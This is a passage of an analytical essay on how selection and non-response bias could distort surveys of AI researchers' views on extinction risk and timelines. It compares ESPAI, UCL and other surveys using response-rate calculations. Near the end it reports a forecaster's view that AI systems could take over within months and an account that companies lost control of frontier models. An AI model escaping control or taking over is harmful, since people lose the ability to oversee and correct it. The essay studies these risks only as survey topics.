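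People give up on surveys for many ordinary reasons, so this worst case is unlikely. But the 2022 figures are compatible with a bias that the 2023 figures largely rule out. It isn't clear why completion improved so much, though the reward the team offered everyone in 2023 may have helped.

Other surveys had completion rates between those of the two rounds or below both. In the survey on subjective experience, 86% of the researchers who answered the first question completed every part. In the UCL survey, 70% of the people who started completed it, compared with 81% of those who opened ESPAI in 2023.

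People who stayed in ESPAI rarely skipped questions. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-text and follow-up questions. The most-skipped question, which 90.3% answered, was about how many years it would take before AI could fully automate the job of "AI researcher". That question is highly relevant to the people surveyed, so difficulty or discomfort probably explains the skipping better than irrelevance does. Everyone who saw the question about the long-run effects of HLMI answered it, probably because they could not continue without answering.

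People who find a survey irrelevant may answer it carelessly instead of skipping it. The team discarded up to 1,356 of 17,793 responses (7.6%) about when AI would reach various milestones, mostly because they were incomplete or because the probabilities fell over time, which is logically impossible. Misunderstanding probably explains many of these, but lack of interest could also contribute. In the gun-control experiment, people with an unfavourable view of the sponsor were more likely to give the same answer to every item in a grid. Someone who finds an AI survey irrelevant might do the same to reach the end and collect the $50, and would still count towards the 95% who finished.

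## Are people worried about AI over-represented, and how much would it matter?

The best-known results of ESPAI's 2023 round concern risk. Most respondents (57.8%) gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. Critics suspect that this figure is too high because researchers who worry about AI were more willing to answer. Katja Grace thinks that any such effect is probably small. Nobody knows what the people who didn't answer think, so the dispute is about how much more willing worried researchers would have to be to change the result substantially, and whether a difference that large is plausible.

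### The critics' case

Grace (2024) presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 6 January 2024. A commenter objected that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would probably have answered it differently. The commenter credited the team with trying to limit this bias but remained sceptical of a survey that 85% of the people invited had not answered. Of those invited, 2,778 people answered and 15,681 did not.

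The survey's funding strengthens the suspicion. Grace and colleagues list Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, and Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available, and it has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity. Researchers who know of these links have a reason to ignore the invitation if they dislike the movement, and to respond if they share its fears. Both reactions would increase the share of respondents who are worried about AI.

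AI Impacts acknowledges that people who work on existential risk from AI are probably more likely to take part. It also reports that a handful of people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. Researchers who find the subject silly seem unlikely to go to the same trouble.

The 15% response rate is respectable for a survey this large, but that doesn't make the answers representative, since other large surveys may be biased too. In defence of the rate, Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, which suggests that a survey sent to more than 20,000 people should get about 10%. In the comments under *2022 ai expert survey results*, a member of the team that ran the previous round wrote that they had no data on selection bias and couldn't think of a good way to measure it.

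Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face told Scientific American that the six venues still did not include FAccT or AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Many researchers at those conferences worry a great deal about AI, but more about discrimination or surveillance than about extinction. ESPAI could therefore have too many people with one kind of worry and too few with another.

### What the response rate allows

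In principle, the people who didn't answer could hold any opinion. If none of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, the share among everyone invited would be 8.7% (15% of 57.8%). If all of them would have, the share would be 93.7% (8.7% plus 85%). The survey can't narrow this range without some assumption about the 85% who didn't answer.

Both limits would require an extremely implausible pattern of responses, though. The true share could be 8.7% only if every worried researcher on the list had answered and only 7% of the unworried ones had. It could be 93.7% only if every unworried researcher had answered and only 9% of the worried ones had.

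A more useful approach is to ask how much keener one side would have to be. Let k be the selection ratio, meaning how many times as likely people who hold a view are to answer as people who don't. If s is the share of respondents who hold the view, the share of everyone invited who hold it is:

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

If people who hold a view are k times as likely to answer as people who don't, the odds of the view among respondents are k times the true odds. Among respondents, the odds of giving at least 5% were 57.8 to 42.2, or 1.37 to 1. If people who held that view were 1.37 times as likely to answer, the true odds would be even and there would be no majority.

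| Selection ratio | Response rate of people giving at least 5% | Response rate of everyone else | True share giving at least 5% | True share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 15% | 15% | 57.8% | 38% |
| 1.2 | 16.3% | 13.6% | 53.3% | 33.8% |
| 1.37 | 17.3% | 12.7% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 21.3% | 10.7% | 40.6% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 9.2% | 31.3% | 17.0% |
| 5.5 | 43.5% | 7.9% | 19.9% | 10.0% |

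(The last column applies the same ratio to people who gave at least 10%, who were 38% of respondents.)

A ratio of 1.37 is not large. It corresponds to response rates of about 17% among people who would give at least 5% and 13% among the rest, or a correlation of only 0.07 between holding the view and answering the survey. About 2,700 people answered this question, and those who gave at least 5% outnumbered the rest by roughly 420. If the survey's subject or sponsors put off about 420 sceptics who would otherwise have answered, their answers would have erased that majority.

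Differences this large did occur between other groups. By the earlier estimate, about 17% of academics and others outside industry answered, against 10% of industry researchers, a ratio of 1.7. Opinions about extinction should affect response rates less than jobs do, because the invitation didn't mention risk, but a ratio of 1.37 is still quite plausible. A ratio of 3 is much less plausible, since it would exceed every difference the team found for employer, gender, region or citations.

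### Why "most researchers" is fragile

The same selection ratio can make one summary of the results false while another stays true. The claim that most researchers give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome is false if the true share is below 50%, and the share in the survey was only 57.8%. The claim that a substantial minority do would hold under much stronger selection. If a substantial minority means at least one in five, worried researchers would have to be about 5.5 times as likely to answer as the others before that claim became false. That would mean that 43% of them answered, compared with 8% of everyone else.

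The headline median of 5% is as fragile as the majority, because the median is 5% or above only if at least half of the answers are. If the true share of answers at 5% or above were 48%, the median would fall below 5%, perhaps to 2% or 3%. Newspapers could then no longer report that the typical researcher sees a 5% risk, even though the underlying opinions would have changed very little.

Other results from the same survey can withstand more selection, as the next table shows.

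| Result, 2023 | Share of respondents | Ratio that removes the majority | Ratio that reduces the share to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information, such as deepfakes, deserves substantial or extreme concern | 86% | 6.1 | 25 |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 70% | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| At least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 57.8% | 1.37 | 5.5 |
| At least a 10% chance that humans' inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 51.4% | 1.06 | 4.2 |
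| At least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI | 38% | – | 2.5 |

Over-representation of worried people could not plausibly overturn the finding on false information. The 51.4% figure does not support a claim about "most researchers", because the majority would disappear if worried researchers were 1.06 times as likely to respond as others, and with 661 answers, chance alone could also produce it.

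### Is a 5% answer a sign of worry?

Many people who give an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance probably aren't worried enough for it to affect whether they answer, which weakens the critics' argument. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. When asked about other people's concerns over future risks from AI, 55% of respondents attributed them "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

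Respondents were also split on how fast AI should advance. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues report that 38% would feel most optimistic if progress were faster over the next five years, and 35% if it were slower. A sample full of people alarmed by AI would surely have leaned more towards slowing down. The split suggests that alarm was not the usual reason for answering, though it doesn't rule out selection, since people who didn't answer might have been even keener on faster progress.

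Over-representation of the most alarmed researchers would mostly affect the more extreme figures. About one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance. If these people had been three times as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be 3.6%. The share giving at least 5% would fall only from 57.8% to 54.8%, because most of this larger group gave less than 25%. For this group to no longer be a majority, people with milder opinions would also have to be over-represented. For example, everyone who gave at least 10% would have to have been about 1.7 times as likely to answer as the rest.

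AI safety researchers alone are too few to change the result much. If they were 2% of those invited and answered three times as often as others, they would make up about 6% of respondents. If they also all gave at least 5%, the true share of those invited who would give at least 5% would be 56%.

### Respondents with a strong interest

Grace's first reply to the critics is that few respondents had a particular interest in the subject. When asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% chose "a great deal", described in the survey as "This has been a particular interest of mine". When asked how much they had thought about when HLMI will arrive, 7.6% chose that answer. AI Impacts treats the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community.

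The limit is reasonable, and it holds up under an extreme correction. Even if all of the 10.3% had given at least 5% and were removed from the results, 53% of the remaining respondents would still have given at least 5%. That correction removes too many people, because some researchers with a strong interest belong in the target population. But 53% is a thin majority, and a selection ratio of 1.13 among the remaining respondents would eliminate it.

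The reply is weaker as a limit on selection by interest in general. People don't need a particular interest in a subject to find a survey about it slightly more attractive. The next answer down was "a lot", for people who had thought enough to have their own views. According to the group sizes that Grace and colleagues report, 1,113 people chose one of the top two answers, about 41% of the respondents. (Those group sizes come from a table with other problems, discussed below.)

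### Respondents with little interest

Grace's second reply is stronger. AI Impacts looked separately at respondents who had given the subject "a little" or "very little" thought, meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who have barely thought about a topic are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it, and they are less likely to have heard of Grace or of earlier rounds.

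This largely rebuts the claim that interest in AI risk produced the 5% median. A median of 5% means that at least half of the group gave 5% or more. If that is true of people with little, moderate and strong interest, the overall median will be at least 5% however many of each responded. AI Impacts doesn't report a separate median for the moderate group, but it would be odd if that group were less worried than both of the others.

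Having too many interested people in the sample could still inflate the higher figures. On the extinction questions, the median answer among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject was 9%, so over-representing them would raise the share of respondents giving 10% or more.

However, the comparison can't show whether researchers who dislike the survey's premise are less likely to answer. Some researchers may have hardly thought about superintelligence because the idea seems foolish to them, and they may close the survey for the same reason. Suppose 1,000 researchers with little interest are invited, of whom 400 would give at least 5% and 600 would give less. If 20% of the first group and 13% of the second answer, there will be 80 answers of at least 5% and 78 below it. The low-interest median will be about 5%, as AI Impacts found, even though only 40% of the invited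 researchers would give at least 5%.

This comparison also can't show how many informed sceptics refused the survey, because they wouldn't have been in the low-interest group even if they had answered. Thomas Dietterich, for example, read the questions before declining, and has presumably thought about advanced AI more than "a little".

The main evidence against a large effect of this kind is that few people left after seeing the questions, as the previous section explained. That makes mass avoidance unlikely, but a ratio of 1.37 requires only that about a quarter of the unworried people who would otherwise have answered stayed away.

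### Logos, names and funders

Grace's third reply is based on the 2022 invitations described earlier, which drew similar response rates regardless of which logos they carried. Grace doubts that the logos of AI Impacts or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could have done much to encourage people to take part without a visible effect on those rates. However, the trial was uncontrolled, and Grace used the more promising versions more often.

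Even a careful trial could miss the over-representation of worried people if it counted only replies. Suppose half of the people invited are worried about AI, and 8.5% of each half reply when the invitation has a neutral logo. With a logo associated with AI safety, 10% of the worried half and 7% of the other half might reply. The overall response rate would still be 8.5%, but the selection ratio would be 1.43, enough to create a false majority, with 59% of respondents worried about AI. Comparing the answers received under each logo would have been more informative.

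AI Impacts has better evidence that recognition of the organisers matters little. Two earlier rounds had targeted authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey added four venues, which brought in many people who had never been invited. If the survey's reputation attracted worried people and put off everyone else, the two groups should have answered differently, but their answers were similar. For example, their forecasts for HLMI differed by about three months, and AI Impacts says that their answers on existential risk were similar too. The comparison is imperfect because some authors publish at both old and new venues, and anyone could have read about earlier rounds in the press.

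AI Impacts also points out that the median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when the organisation was almost unknown. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a median at a round number can stay the same while opinions shift. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but the median was 5% in both years. A change in the selection ratio by a factor of 1.5 could explain the whole fall, but so could real changes of opinion or the higher completion rate in 2023.

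Grace's answer on funding addresses the suspicion that AI Impacts biases its surveys deliberately. AI Impacts says that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please funders, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce non-response bias and then create that bias on purpose. Grace also told Scientific American that beliefs within AI Impacts are "more all over the place than people think". These are fair replies to suspicions of dishonesty, but an honest team can still attract an unrepresentative sample, because how the people invited see the sponsors can affect whether they respond.

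AI Impacts accepts that some non-response bias remains and lists it among the survey's most serious limitations, but considers it implausible that the bias substantially affects the results. That judgement is reasonable for the claim that many researchers take extinction seriously, but too confident for the claim that more than half give it at least a 5% chance.

### A table that does not add up

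One published result seems to give the critics much stronger evidence. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. Among people who had thought "a little" or "very little", the share was 34%. With a gap that wide, even modest over-representation of interested people would noticeably inflate the overall share above 10%.

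These figures contradict others in the same paper. If 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%, but the paper gives this group's median on this question as 5%. The two percentages also imply that about 1,000 people in the two groups answered above 10%, but only about 1,030 people in the whole sample (38%) answered 10% or more. So fewer than 30 (about 3%) of the roughly 970 people who had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought could have answered that high, compared with 34% and 71% in the groups on either side.

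The same table's figures for extremely good outcomes are inconsistent. It shows that 41% of people who had thought more and 68% of people who had thought less gave such an outcome a chance above 10%. Those shares are impossible given the medians, which are 15% for people who had thought more and 10% for people who had thought less. Swapping the two columns would fix the figures for good outcomes, but not the 71%.

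The preprint contains the same numbers, so comparing the two versions doesn't resolve the problem. Anyone could recalculate the table from the team's published anonymised data, but until someone does, neither side should rely on the 34% and 71% figures. The medians of 5% and 9% on the extinction questions are safer to use, and suggest a smaller difference in the same direction. As Grace and colleagues note, people may think more about the subject because they are already concerned, so the difference doesn't show that thinking about AI makes researchers more worried.

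### A survey openly about AI safety

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did much less to hide its subject. Its consent form told people they would answer questions about their familiarity with AI safety and read a short excerpt from "an AI threat model or related material", so someone with no patience for the topic could leave at that point.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, but most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded the survey and had Field as a member. The paper reports a sample of 111, of whom 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% did something else. These percentages fit groups of 57, 14, 8 and 7 people, which add up to 86, not 111. The other 25 probably left the survey before the question about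 their work.

The survey asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them.

| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
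|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The paper's abstract says that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this is the share who knew it well or fairly well. It excludes those who had only heard of it or knew a little about it.

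Most respondents were therefore not well read in AI safety, even though the survey seemed designed for people who were. Some sceptics also took part. While 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both statements. One respondent dismissed the assigned reading as having "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

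Respondents who knew these ideas better tended to be more concerned, so having too many of them would bias the results toward concern. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AIs, compared with 41% of the others. But familiarity was only weakly linked to overall concern, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated. If respondents were half a standard deviation more familiar with instrumental convergence than the people invited, the average score for "overstated" would be only about 0.14 lower on a five-point scale.

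Removing the safety researchers makes a similar difference, raising that average from 3.13 to about 3.29. The change is small because there were so few of them, even though their own average was 1.57. Their share of the sample is also weak evidence about self-selection, because Field sought them out.

Field warns that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond and sceptics less likely, and suggests that reporting academics, industry staff and safety researchers separately may reduce the bias. Separate reporting does stop a surplus of safety researchers from distorting the figures for academics. But it can't correct those figures if academics who care about AI safety were also more willing to answer than other academics.

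## Do surveys that recruit differently reach different conclusions?

Surveys of AI experts usually differ in whom the organisers invited, what they asked and when, so comparisons are easiest to interpret when organisers put the same questions to people they recruited through different channels.

### The same questions, put to different groups

Müller and Bostrom surveyed groups recruited in different ways in 2012–2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, using a looser definition of HLMI than ESPAI's. The table gives each group's response rate, median dates for HLMI and views on what would follow it.

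| Group | Answered | 50% chance of HLMI | 90% chance of HLMI | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe, given HLMI (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-AI conferences | 65% | 2040 | 2065 | 90% | 24% |
| Philosophy of AI conference | 49% | 2048 | 2080 | 60% | 18% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29% | 2050 | 2070 | 50% | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 | 2093 | 55% | 6% |

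The groups roughly agreed on when HLMI would arrive. Their dates for a 10% chance all fell between 2020 and 2024, and their dates for a 50% chance differed by at most ten years. They disagreed much more about the danger. The general-AI group put the chance of catastrophe four times as high as the Greek researchers did. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, though they say that the vast majority of people at the general-AI conferences do technical work. Commitment to the idea of general AI may better explain the disagreement.

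The groups that saw the most danger also had the highest response rates, which raised the combined estimate of risk. The mean chance of catastrophe across all respondents was 18%, but it would have been about 12% if each group had counted in proportion to the number of people invited. With the same weighting, the combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI would probably have been closer to 2050 than to the published 2040.

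Older polls also gave very different answers depending on where the organisers found people, although their questions differed too. Of 123 people polled at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended, 50 said machines would take more than 50 years to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said they never would. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave a 50% chance of AI doing Nobel-level research by 2045.

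Recruiting from different parts of the same research community seems to matter much less. In ESPAI, the HLMI dates forecast by respondents from the old and new venues were only three months apart.

The wording of a question can matter more than how respondents are recruited. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The first group's forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, and the second group's gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been close, and the team does not know why they were 69 years apart. Both groups came from the same list, so recruitment can't be the reason.

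### Forecasters and experts on extinction

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared forecasts from AI experts, experts on existential risk in general, and superforecasters, who were chosen for their excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among experts on existential risk.

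The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', so the choice of group greatly affects the answer to this question. It is harder to tell which group to believe, because superforecasters may be better at avoiding dramatic predictions or may know too little about AI. People who specialise in existential risk may have chosen the subject because they were already worried, which could explain why their median was the highest.

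The AI experts' median of 3% is fairly close to ESPAI's 2023 median of 5%, although the two groups were recruited in quite different ways. ESPAI's 5% is for the version of its question that covered the next 100 years. That version also counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which should make the number somewhat higher.

Wording might still account for part of the gap between experts and superforecasters, because estimates of very small probabilities are sensitive to how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which some people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than under the usual wording (six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million).

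AI Impacts replies that, to its knowledge, this effect has appeared only once, and that the lower numbers aren't necessarily more reliable. It adds that someone who means a tiny probability but feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good argument against reading ESPAI's 5% as "almost zero", but a weaker defence of the exact figure, since people who are unsure could choose 5% simply because it sounds small.

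### ESPAI and UCL on existential risk

The two largest surveys described here appear to conflict most sharply. In ESPAI's 2023 round, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the UCL survey, only 3% named existential risk when asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not".

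| | ESPAI, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Probability of an outcome as bad as extinction | The one thing that worries you most, in your own words |
| Share reported | People who gave at least 10% | People whose answer mentioned existential risk |
| People invited | Authors at six venues in the previous year | Authors of preprints posted since 2020 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Fielded | October 2023 | June and July 2024 |

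If the two questions measured the same thing and UCL's 3.4% (the unrounded figure) was the true share, researchers who held this view would have to have been about 17 times as likely as everyone else to answer ESPAI for its result to reach 38%. The largest comparable ratio in the 2023 data was about 1.7, between people outside industry and people in it. A higher response rate among concerned researchers could well have moved ESPAI's result by several points, but it can't plausibly explain this gap.

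Payment and the choice of author list would affect the results mainly by changing who answers, so the same calculation applies to them. The UCL data also allow a more direct check on the list, because three-quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involve AI. Even if all those who mentioned existential risk were in this group, they would make up only 4.5% of it.

Inviting more people who expect very capable AI would also have done little to raise the share of respondents who worried most about existential risk or alignment. O'Donovan and colleagues found that this share was 5% among respondents who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable and 1% among those who disagreed, so even a sample drawn entirely from the first group would have produced a figure of about 5%.

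Opinion may also have changed in the eight months between the surveys, but probably not by enough to explain the difference in their results. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points. Another fall of that size would have reduced the share to 28%.

The remaining explanation is that the surveys asked different questions, so both results could be true of the same people. In a group of 1,000 researchers, 380 might give extinction at least a 10% chance. If 30 of those 380 named it as their greatest worry, along with 4 of the other 620, a survey using ESPAI's question would find 38% and one using UCL's would find 3.4%. The remaining 350 would take extinction seriously but worry more about something else. One of them might think that deepfakes are almost certain to disrupt elections and that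 AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity some decades from now. That person could consistently name deepfakes as their greatest worry.

In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. These shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have held both views. UCL's open question allowed people with both views to mention only one.

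The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The researchers coded the answers by hand after trying software without success. They classified "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" as existential risk, but classified an answer about using AI for high-stakes decisions "without knowing that is aligned with our interests" as alignment and control.

| Category in the UCL survey | Share of answers |
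|---|---|
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| All five, if no answer counted twice | 12.0% |

ESPAI's questions about "severe disempowerment" arguably cover worries from several of these categories. The true total is probably below 12%, because one answer could receive up to three codes and some answers were about milder problems. But 12% would still be more than the survey's largest single category, malicious use, at 10.6%. The team did combine categories elsewhere, reporting that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% leaves out a larger group who worried about control or alignment.

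Even with a generous count, most researchers who give extinction a 10% chance don't name it as their main worry. That is odd if they mean the number literally, since a 10% chance of human extinction would outweigh almost any other harm. Some may have given the number without much thought, or care less about events that seem distant. Others may have had something short of extinction in mind. AI Impacts says it isn't clear what "extremely bad outcomes" respondents imagine, and that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other issues.

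ESPAI's 38% is therefore a poor measure of how many researchers are alarmed, and UCL's 3% is a poor measure of how many think a catastrophe is possible.

Answers to the two surveys were more alike when the questions were similar. In the UCL survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and in ESPAI, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Misinformation ranked high among concerns in both. Bao and colleagues, whose list came mostly from journals, found that 40.9% of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, while 20.6% were simply positive. A worried but broadly favourable view of AI seems to appear whichever authors the organisers invite.

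### What the two teams say about each other

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings. In their view, asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are and excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also mention that ESPAI's organisers focus on existential risk.

The complaint about probabilities has some merit, given the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. AI Impacts agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but defends asking for them. It argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that researchers' answers disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The UCL question would have tested that claim poorly because it records only each person's greatest worry.

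The complaint about other risks is less fair. ESPAI asked about misinformation, inequality and authoritarian control, and half of the respondents saw those questions before any mention of extinction. However, the organisers chose the list of risks in advance, so the survey couldn't reveal worries they hadn't thought of. UCL's open question let respondents raise their own worries, and 5.1% named hype.

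AI Impacts says the UCL survey had a lower response rate, was not transparent about how it chose people, excluded about 20% of completed questionnaires, and doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. The last criticism is the most serious. The UCL team concedes that people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative, but doesn't compare its respondents with the people who ignored the invitation.

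The criticism about transparency is now weaker. The UCL paper of March 2026 describes how the team built its list and drew names from it. It also explains that the team excluded 1,058 of the 5,318 completed questionnaires because those respondents had not ticked "yes" to consent. The rule is defensible, but it isn't clear why a fifth of respondents had not ticked "yes", or whether their opinions differed from the rest.

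The UCL team also draws too broad a conclusion from its open question when it infers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" and not as potential superintelligence. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, so agreeing doesn't necessarily mean expecting superintelligence, but a researcher who worries most about misuse today may still expect far more powerful systems later.

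In the survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This doesn't necessarily conflict with UCL's 51%, because someone can believe both that AGI is inevitable and that it will need new methods.

### Newer surveys and older opinions

AI Impacts posted the results of ESPAI's 2024 round in September 2026, about 21 months after the survey. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the survey covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in the month the results appeared, though formal validation could take several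 years.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). In ESPAI's 2023 round, only 35% said they would feel most optimistic if AI progress were slower over the next five years.

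The difference does not show that opinion changed. "Slowing or stopping" frontier development combines two positions, and someone could support either while wanting faster progress on medical AI. The meaning of the majority also depends on who was invited and what share of them answered. For example, if 55% of respondents were in favour but supporters had been 1.22 times as likely to answer as everyone else, only about half of those invited would have been in favour. An invitation that mentioned catastrophic risk could easily have caused that difference in response rates.

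Another sign that opinion has moved came in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Surveys of authors have the most trouble reaching these people. The UCL sample included fewer than 980 people from industry and government combined, and most of those in industry probably didn't work at frontier companies.

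Unlike a survey, a signed statement records only the people who agree, so this one shows that at least 1,171 employees supported the request but not what share of their colleagues did. The signers asked for the tools to make a slowdown possible, which doesn't necessarily mean they want to slow down now.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how some forecasters revised their predictions in November, after a report on how fast AI research was accelerating. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. These people are prominent because of their views on AI, so they are a poor guide to what the average researcher thinks.

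Surveys fielded in 2023 and 2024 should be cited as a record of what respondents thought at the time, not as a description of opinion in late 2026. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Researchers have since seen much larger advances than those that preceded that shift.

Even surveys from 2026 can become outdated within months. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security practitioners. Its lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, says that after the survey closed, companies lost control of frontier models in recent cybersecurity incidents, which would surely have influenced the results.

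### Whose forecasts held up?

Another way to compare groups is to check their past forecasts against what happened. If one kind of expert is consistently more accurate, it matters a lot whether a survey includes enough of them. Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, compared several groups' predictions with about 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments those leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

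| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average expert, superforecaster or member of the public | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
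| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The make-up of a group seems to affect accuracy, but less than one might hope. On LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts, the superforecasters and the public all had average forecasts below 23%, and AI reached 53% a year early. Any weighting of the three groups would also have given an average below 23%, so better recruitment among the same kinds of people couldn't have fixed the error.

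*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a common criticism of expert surveys, that selection effects may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If so, expert forecasts should have been too early. On these measures they were too late, so more such optimists would have made them more accurate.

Todd's comparison also weakens one reason for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction to the AI experts' 3%, because people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitics did worse than AI experts at predicting AI. The experts' 3% could still be wrong, since someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve but misjudge how dangerous it will be. However, the two predictions are connected, because anyone who expected AI to advance slowly had less reason to expect a catastrophe by 2100.

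The ranking is a limited guide to whom future surveys should include. When progress is unusually fast, the people who predicted the fastest progress rank highest, and company leaders have commercial reasons to make such predictions. In a slower period, the same habit would have put them last. The measures also tend to rise together, so five forecasts that were too low are weaker evidence than five independent mistakes.

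Forecasters did better on the wider economy than on what AI systems could do, where the public and the superforecasters were least accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, finds that they were right.

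## What can survey designers do about it?

### Paying people to answer

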